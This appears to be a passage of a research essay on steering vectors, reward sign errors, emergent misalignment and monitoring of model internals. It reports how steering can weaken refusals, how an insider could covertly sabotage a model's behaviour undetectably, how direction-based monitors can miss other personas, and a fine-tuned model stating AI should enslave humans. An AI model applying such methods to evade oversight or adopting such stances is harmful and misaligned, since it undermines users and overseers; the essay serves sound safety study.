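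A conscientious professional also does good work no matter who benefits, so the first result does not necessarily mean that the preferences are empty. But the models' work got worse when winning would fund a harmful cause. Zhou and Ackerman chose causes that developers had probably trained the models to avoid. So a trained aversion to harm affected the work, but the rest of the ranking apparently did not.

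This fits the subtraction experiments on Gemma, where pushing a harmless passage down the preference scale made the model treat it as unethical. It also fits a study by Slama and colleagues, which Zhou and Ackerman cite, where models' preferences predicted their advice about donations and their refusals but had mixed or no effects on task performance. Fitted utilities thus seem to predict what a model will choose or refuse better than how hard it will try.

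### What a model says about risk and what it does

Steering allows a more direct comparison of what a model says and what it does, because researchers can add the same vector while the model answers a questionnaire and while it makes a decision. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) did this with four open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They measured behaviour with two games in which a player can keep turning over cards or pumping up a balloon to earn more, at the risk of losing the reward. They measured self-reports with a personality questionnaire and a survey about willingness to take risks.

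They built directions in nine ways and compared their effects with those of random directions. The table shows how often each kind had a clear effect, counting each combination of method, model and game or questionnaire as one test.

| Source of the direction | Choices in the games | Questionnaire answers |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions of a risk-taker or a personality | 0 of 40 | 31 of 40 |
| The model's own choices in a game | 16 of 16 | Weak and inconsistent |
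| Instructions to take or avoid risk in a game | 11 of 16 | 24 of 32 |

Making a model describe itself as bold did not make it play boldly, and making it play boldly barely changed how it described itself. The instructions seemed to affect both, but much of their influence on the games came from cues such as "choose a larger number". When Kocielnik and colleagues removed those cues from the vectors, only 32% of the effect on behaviour remained, compared with 74% for vectors built from the model's own choices.

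The directions for words and deeds were nearly perpendicular, so the researchers could combine them and reverse only one:

v = (1 − β) · B + s · β · S

B is a direction that changes behaviour, S is one that changes self-reports, β sets the balance between them, and s is +1 or −1. The researchers scaled the result to a standard length. If B is (1, 0), S is (0, 1) and β is 0.5, the two combinations before scaling are (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, −0.5). Subtracting the first lowers both reported and actual risk-taking. Adding the second raises actual risk-taking but makes the model describe itself as more cautious.

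With s at +1, self-reports and behaviour moved in the same direction in 91% of cases. With s at −1, they moved in opposite directions in 77.4% of cases, up from 8.5%. Self-reports and behaviour were not entirely independent, since this split was harder to produce in some models than in others, but it occurred at least 69% of the time in every model.

These experiments cover only one trait, and the "behaviour" was single decisions that the researchers read from the probabilities of possible answers. Still, the results suggest that the source of a handle matters a great deal. The learned word for "good" came from scores a model gave its answers, while the preference vector came from choices between tasks. Two such handles could measure different things in the same model, and reversing one might leave the other unchanged.

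### New tasks and longer contexts

The risk-taking study also found that a direction built from a model's choices in one game kept only 7% of its effect in the other, although both games are supposed to measure willingness to take risks. The direction therefore captured something about how to play a particular game more than a general taste for risk.

Even vectors for writing style can fail to carry over to new tasks. In *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026) built vectors for 36 writing preferences a user might have, such as a formal tone, rhyme or the use of emojis. They tuned each vector on short questions, then used it for summaries and emails. On the short questions, a formal tone and step-by-step structure were among the easiest to produce, while rhyme and screenplay style were among the hardest. Many vectors had a weaker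 effect on the new tasks, particularly in summaries. A few had a stronger effect, including the one for tweet style.

Part of this difference may come from the measurements, because Subbiah and colleagues used one model to score the original answers from 0 to 100 and another to score the new tasks on a five-point scale. They also found that traits became harder to express as they added more vectors at once. This matters for a request such as "good, but short", which needs two handles to work together.

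A model's preferences could also drift as a conversation gets longer. Mazeika and colleagues placed their questions inside long records of software work and measured the utilities of seven options at ten points. For GPT-4o-mini, the lines fitted to these utilities had slopes from −0.06 to 0.07. If the slopes are changes per measurement, the steepest amounts to about 0.6 over the whole record, on a scale from roughly −3 to 3. Mazeika and colleagues describe the drift as minimal.

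However, the software records had nothing to do with the choices. Stability when irrelevant text is added shows that a preference isn't random, but not that it would stay the same in a conversation about the subject. A long argument about one of the outcomes would be a harder test. So would a request to play another character, which considerably changed the preferences of Gilg and colleagues' models.

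### A circle of values

A set of values can also be coherent in how the values relate to each other. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz proposed that human values form a circle. Neighbouring values, such as achievement and power, support each other, while values on opposite sides, such as self-direction and conformity, conflict. The theory therefore predicts that reversing a value should promote the values opposite it, so turning away from self-direction should lead towards conformity and not just indifference to independence.

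Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Geometry*, tested whether steering vectors have this structure. They used a version of the theory with 20 values, spaced 18 degrees apart, so the predicted similarity between two values is:

similarity = cos(18° · number of steps between them)

The theory predicts that neighbouring values will have a similarity of 0.95, values five steps apart 0, and opposites, which are ten steps apart, −1. The researchers built a vector for each value from questions with two answers, one expressing the value and one neutral. They then compared the angles between the vectors with the predicted ones.

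The table shows the rank correlations for Qwen3.5-9B. A correlation of 1 would mean that the vectors rank the pairs of values by similarity exactly as predicted.

| How the researchers made the vectors | Before assistant training | After assistant training |
|---|---|---|
| Differences between sparse autoencoder features | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| Differences between mean activations | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Training on both signs (BiPO) | 0.12 | −0.01 |
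| Training to make the desired answers likelier | 0.11 | 0.06 |

The first two methods recovered part of the circle, and larger models matched it more closely, but a correlation of 0.51 leaves most of the variation unexplained. The match was also weaker in the model with assistant training, the kind people normally use. The last two methods steered individual values about as well as the others but showed almost no sign of the circle. Even BiPO, which trains a vector to work in both directions, did not place opposing values opposite each other.

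The circle also predicted some side effects. When Abootorabi and colleagues steered towards one value, the first two methods tended to strengthen compatible values and weaken opposing ones. The other two methods had much less predictable effects. A vector can therefore steer its target value well without fitting into a wider system of values.

This support for opposing values is relative to averages, which matters for reversal. The researchers subtracted the average of all 20 vectors from each one before measuring the angles, and they measured side effects relative to each vector's average effect and each value's average change. Suppose the vector for self-direction is (3, 1), the one for conformity is (3, −1), and the average is (3, 0). Subtracting the average leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which are exact opposites. The original vectors are only about 37 degrees apart, because both also point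 from neutral answers towards answers that express a value.

Subtracting the original self-direction vector from a neutral activation at (0, 0) would give (−3, −1), which is also further from conformity. Subtracting the version without the average would give (0, −1), on the side of conformity. Abootorabi and colleagues steered only towards values in their transfer tests, so the results don't show whether subtracting either vector would have the predicted effect in practice.

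Even if the values formed a perfect circle, "good" would have no single opposite. Every point on the circle is something people value, so the opposite of one value is another value. Moving away from concern for everyone's welfare would lead towards achievement and power, which can motivate ordinary ambition as well as cruelty.

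## What harm a reversed handle could do

The clearest case of a reversed standard was an accident at OpenAI. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) were training GPT-2, an early language model, to continue passages from books in a cheerful tone. A bug reversed the objective while they were asleep. By the time training finished, the model wrote only sexually explicit text, however innocent the passage.

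### Why the text stayed fluent

People had compared continuations four at a time and picked the most positive one. A second network, the reward model, learned to predict their picks. GPT-2 then wrote about two million continuations, and training favoured those with a high total:

total = r − β · log(p / p₀)

Here r is the reward model's score, p is the probability the model in training assigns to the text, and p₀ is the probability the original model assigned to it. The second term, the KL penalty, grows as the model drifts from its original way of writing. When the researchers left it out, the model wrote strings of repeated words.

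Reversing the whole total would have rewarded drift and produced gibberish. But the bug also reversed the sign of the penalty. Ziegler and colleagues don't print the faulty formula, but two sign changes would cancel out on the penalty and leave this:

total = −r − β · log(p / p₀)

Suppose β is 0.5, and an offensive sentence and a string of gibberish both have a score r of −3. The offensive sentence is close to the model's original writing, so its log(p / p₀) is 5, while the gibberish's is 50. If the total alone were reversed, the gibberish would score higher, with 28 against 5.5 for the offensive sentence. With the bug, the offensive sentence scores higher, with 0.5 against −22 for the gibberish.

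The best possible model under the correct objective gives each text a probability proportional to p₀ · e^(r/β). The bug changes this to p₀ · e^(−r/β). The worst of the text that GPT-2 might well have written becomes far more common, while text it would almost never have written stays rare. With β at 0.5, the probability of a continuation that scores −3, relative to an average one that scores 0, rises about 400-fold from its value before training.

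Reversing the goal of cheerful text produced explicit text rather than, say, sad text because the instructions told the people comparing continuations to treat sexually explicit or otherwise offensive content as strongly negative, even if it was cheerful. As with Gemma's refusals, the result depended on what ranked lowest. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) suggests a safeguard modelled on the cord that lets Toyota's workers halt a production line, which could have let anyone rating the text stop the training.

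### Why reversing a small handle does less

Training could adjust all 774 million of GPT-2's weights. It scored new text at every step, so it kept finding and reinforcing worse text. Gemma's preference vector has 5,376 numbers. Subtracting it makes a single fixed change, with no search for the worst result and no penalty to keep the text fluent.

GPT-2 also had no training as an assistant, so it had not learned to refuse. In the experiments on Gemma, a refusal was often the nearest bad answer. The reward model had learned its standard from people who had identified the worst text, whereas a model that scores its own helpful answers is exposed to very little malicious text.

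Sign errors are easy to make with handles too, because some methods find an axis without identifying which end is good. Checking a few known answers would catch most of these errors.

### Safety effects of ordinary steering vectors

A vector can also affect safety unintentionally. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) tested six open models with vectors for nine traits, such as openness and a preference for short-term rewards. Some of the traits were undesirable, but none was explicitly about refusing harmful requests.

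Steering raised the share of harmful requests that models fulfilled by up to 57 percentage points or lowered it by up to 50, depending on the trait, the model and the wording of the requests. With plainly worded requests, the change was usually under 15 points. Reversing the sign roughly reversed the effect, so the risk came from adding the trait in some cases and subtracting it in others.

Li and colleagues attribute much of this to overlap between the vectors and a direction linked to refusal. In one set of tests, the overlap explained at least 85% of the variation between traits in five of the six models, though each figure is based on only nine traits. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* found no such link for the behaviours it covered, so a small overlap does not guarantee safety. Removing the overlapping part from the vectors reduced their average effect on safety by only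 11% to 25%.

Tests of ability could easily miss the problem. Steering for three of the traits changed four models' MMLU scores by about three points at most.

The preference vector carries a similar risk. Gilg and colleagues found that adding it weakened Gemma's refusals of harmful requests. The vector represents how favourably the model regards a task, even if the task is harmful. A developer who assumed that "more good" was safe, and tested only the reversed handle, would have missed this effect.

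Steering a model towards refusal also has a drawback. Li and colleagues found that a vector that made models harder to misuse also made them refuse many more harmless requests. In a medical or emergency service, those refusals could do real harm.

### Who could use a handle

Installing a learned word or subtracting a vector requires access to a model's internals. Anyone can get that access to an open-weight model, whose weights are free to download. For a closed model, only the developer's staff, people they authorise and anyone who steals the weights have that access.

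A description in ordinary words could get around this limit. Hewitt and colleagues found the word "lack" by questioning an open model, and it also shortened answers from the closed Gemini 2.5 Flash. But this example concerned only length, and most synonyms were much weaker than the learned words.

Long descriptions did better, but they are ordinary instructions, so a provider can screen them like any other request. A synonym that looks harmless to people would be harder to screen.

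Optimised inputs can reach a closed model too. With dysphorics, the possible victims include the models themselves, if their states matter morally.

### Easier ways to get a harmful model

A person who wants malicious output has simpler options than reversing a handle. A role prompt requires no special access, and a prompt was enough to give Gemma a character that preferred harmful tasks. Fine-tuning requires more access, but its effects can spread well beyond the training examples.

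In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o to write code with security flaws. According to Nature Asia's press summary (2026), the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to about 20% of unrelated questions, compared with 0% for the original model. For example, when asked for philosophical thoughts, it said that AI should enslave humans.

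Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that it did not arise when the training code was secure, or insecure but framed as educational. Since the flaws mattered less than their apparent purpose, the model may have learned what sort of character writes such code. That would explain why training on insecure code produced malice, while reversing "good" in an assistant mostly produced refusals.

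Steering can produce emergent misalignment too. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) shows this with vectors taken from models after harmful fine-tuning. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), 20% of the candidate features caused misalignment when researchers steered along them, and the strongest had a larger effect than fine-tuning. But these methods start from a misbehaving model or features linked to misbehaviour, so they don't show that reversing "good" would have the same result.

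Models without safeguards are also easy to find. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted 3,471 original models whose makers had removed safety training, published on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, between January 2024 and early March 2026. It also found 8,164 compressed copies, which are easier to run on ordinary computers. About 89 new originals appeared each month until late 2025, and about 338 a month after that.

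Because of these copies, deleting an original no longer removes the model. 10a Labs also found 1,643 applications that use or recommend such models, and classed 25% of them as explicitly malicious. The other 75% could serve legitimate or harmful purposes. An AI model sorted the Hugging Face entries, so those counts are approximate, but an earlier study, *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), counted 11,598 altered models with an average of about 15,000 downloads each. Hugging Face had flagged only 17% of them.

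A reversed "good" handle adds little for someone who wants help with a crime, but it seems better suited to sabotage. An insider could make a company's model refuse ordinary customers' requests or express doubt about correct work, and nobody could find the cause by inspecting the prompts or the stored weights. The experiments make this plausible, though they tested models in the laboratory, not in a working service.

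A reversed handle is easier to undo than fine-tuning because it leaves the model's weights unchanged. Removing the handle restores the original model exactly.

### Monitoring a direction

The same directions could help protect a model. A monitor can calculate an activation's position along a direction with one weighted sum, which takes little compute, and raise an alarm if the position moves too far. But the meaning of a reading can change with the model's persona, so a probe fitted to the ordinary assistant may fail on a different persona instilled by training.

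There may also be too many directions to monitor. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, the three strongest features in one model each caused a different form of misalignment, so a monitor for a single "evil" direction could miss the others. Ranking features by how much their activity had shifted didn't identify the ones that steered the model best, so a monitor built from the largest shifts might track effects of the misalignment rather than its causes.

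Some directions are hard to extract. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) reports that the usual method couldn't produce a vector for "evil" from one safety-trained model, because the model refused to write the examples. The paper instead estimates the direction from a less safe related model. Auditors who fail to extract a direction therefore can't conclude that the model lacks it.

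### Adding a bad trait to keep it out

*Persona Vectors*, by Chen and colleagues, proposed a less obvious protective use called preventative steering. For example, a developer who needs to fine-tune a model on useful data that also contains flattery can add a flattery vector during training and remove it afterwards. The vector already makes the model flatter people, so training shifts the weights less towards flattery.

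A simple sum shows the idea:

trait in training = trait from the weights + trait from the vector

Suppose matching the training data requires a trait level of 10. If the developer adds a vector that supplies 8, the weights need to learn only 2, and the trait stays at 2 once the vector is removed. If the developer subtracts the vector instead, it supplies −8, so the weights have to learn 18 to match the data. The finished model then has a trait level of 18, which is worse than the 10 it would have had without the vector.

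Real training is less tidy, but there is some evidence of this danger. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that steering a model away from a harmful persona throughout full fine-tuning raised misalignment from about 24% to 51%, while steering in a random direction lowered it. This was a single experiment. In a lighter form of fine-tuning, erasing the persona direction at every step reduced misalignment from 4.75% to 1.6%, so the danger seems to come from pushing the model past zero along that direction. Whether adding or subtracting a vector is safe can therefore depend on when someone does it as well as on what the vector represents.

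Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, tested preventative steering on three open models. They fine-tuned each model on data that encouraged flattery or hallucination, which raised trait scores from 4–34% to at least 89%. At the highest strength they tried, steering left flattery at 28% to 76% and hallucination at 70% to 95%.

The hallucination vector had a much larger effect on refusals than on hallucination. The table compares the models after fine-tuning on the hallucination data.

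| Model | Hallucination score with steering | Harmful requests fulfilled without steering | Harmful requests fulfilled with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95% | 61% | 22% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 77% | 72% | 4% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 70% | 91% | 6% |

The change was in the safe direction here, but Tang and colleagues suggest that much of it may have come from counteracting the fine-tuning's damage to refusals. With the flattery vector, the effects were small and inconsistent across safety tests. On Llama, the rate of unsafe answers rose from 8% to 12% on one test and fell from 8.5% to about 6.5% on another. Each result comes from a single run, so the small differences could be noise.

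Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, compared preventative steering with several other protections across nine training set-ups. In one, the data contained reckless advice about extreme sports, written in French, and the aim was for the model to learn the French without the recklessness. Their own method replaces the steering vector with an adapter trained to misbehave, which they attach while the model learns and discard afterwards.

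On average, the adapters offered better trade-offs between keeping the wanted trait and suppressing the unwanted one, but the results were too uncertain to show how much better. Methods that suppressed the unwanted trait more strongly generally kept less of the wanted one. Preventative steering also worked in two of three set-ups where a prompt couldn't reliably produce the unwanted trait. Both methods require a component that produces bad behaviour on demand, so developers have to keep it secure.

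### Flawed models for testing

Auditors need models with known flaws to check that their tests can find those flaws. A handle could easily produce such a model, and removing the handle would undo the flaw. But a steered model may not resemble one that learned its flaw in training.

*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) studied this difference in two artificial worlds with simple tasks. Adding a single direction easily made a well-behaved model misbehave. Subtracting it from a model trained to misbehave raised the share of desired behaviour only from 55% to 64% in one world and from 38% to 44% in the other. Training had evidently changed more than that direction captured, so a detector that catches steered models could still miss trained ones. A reversed "good" handle would be a particularly poor test of whether auditors can detect hidden malice, because a model that refuses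 harmless requests is easy to spot.
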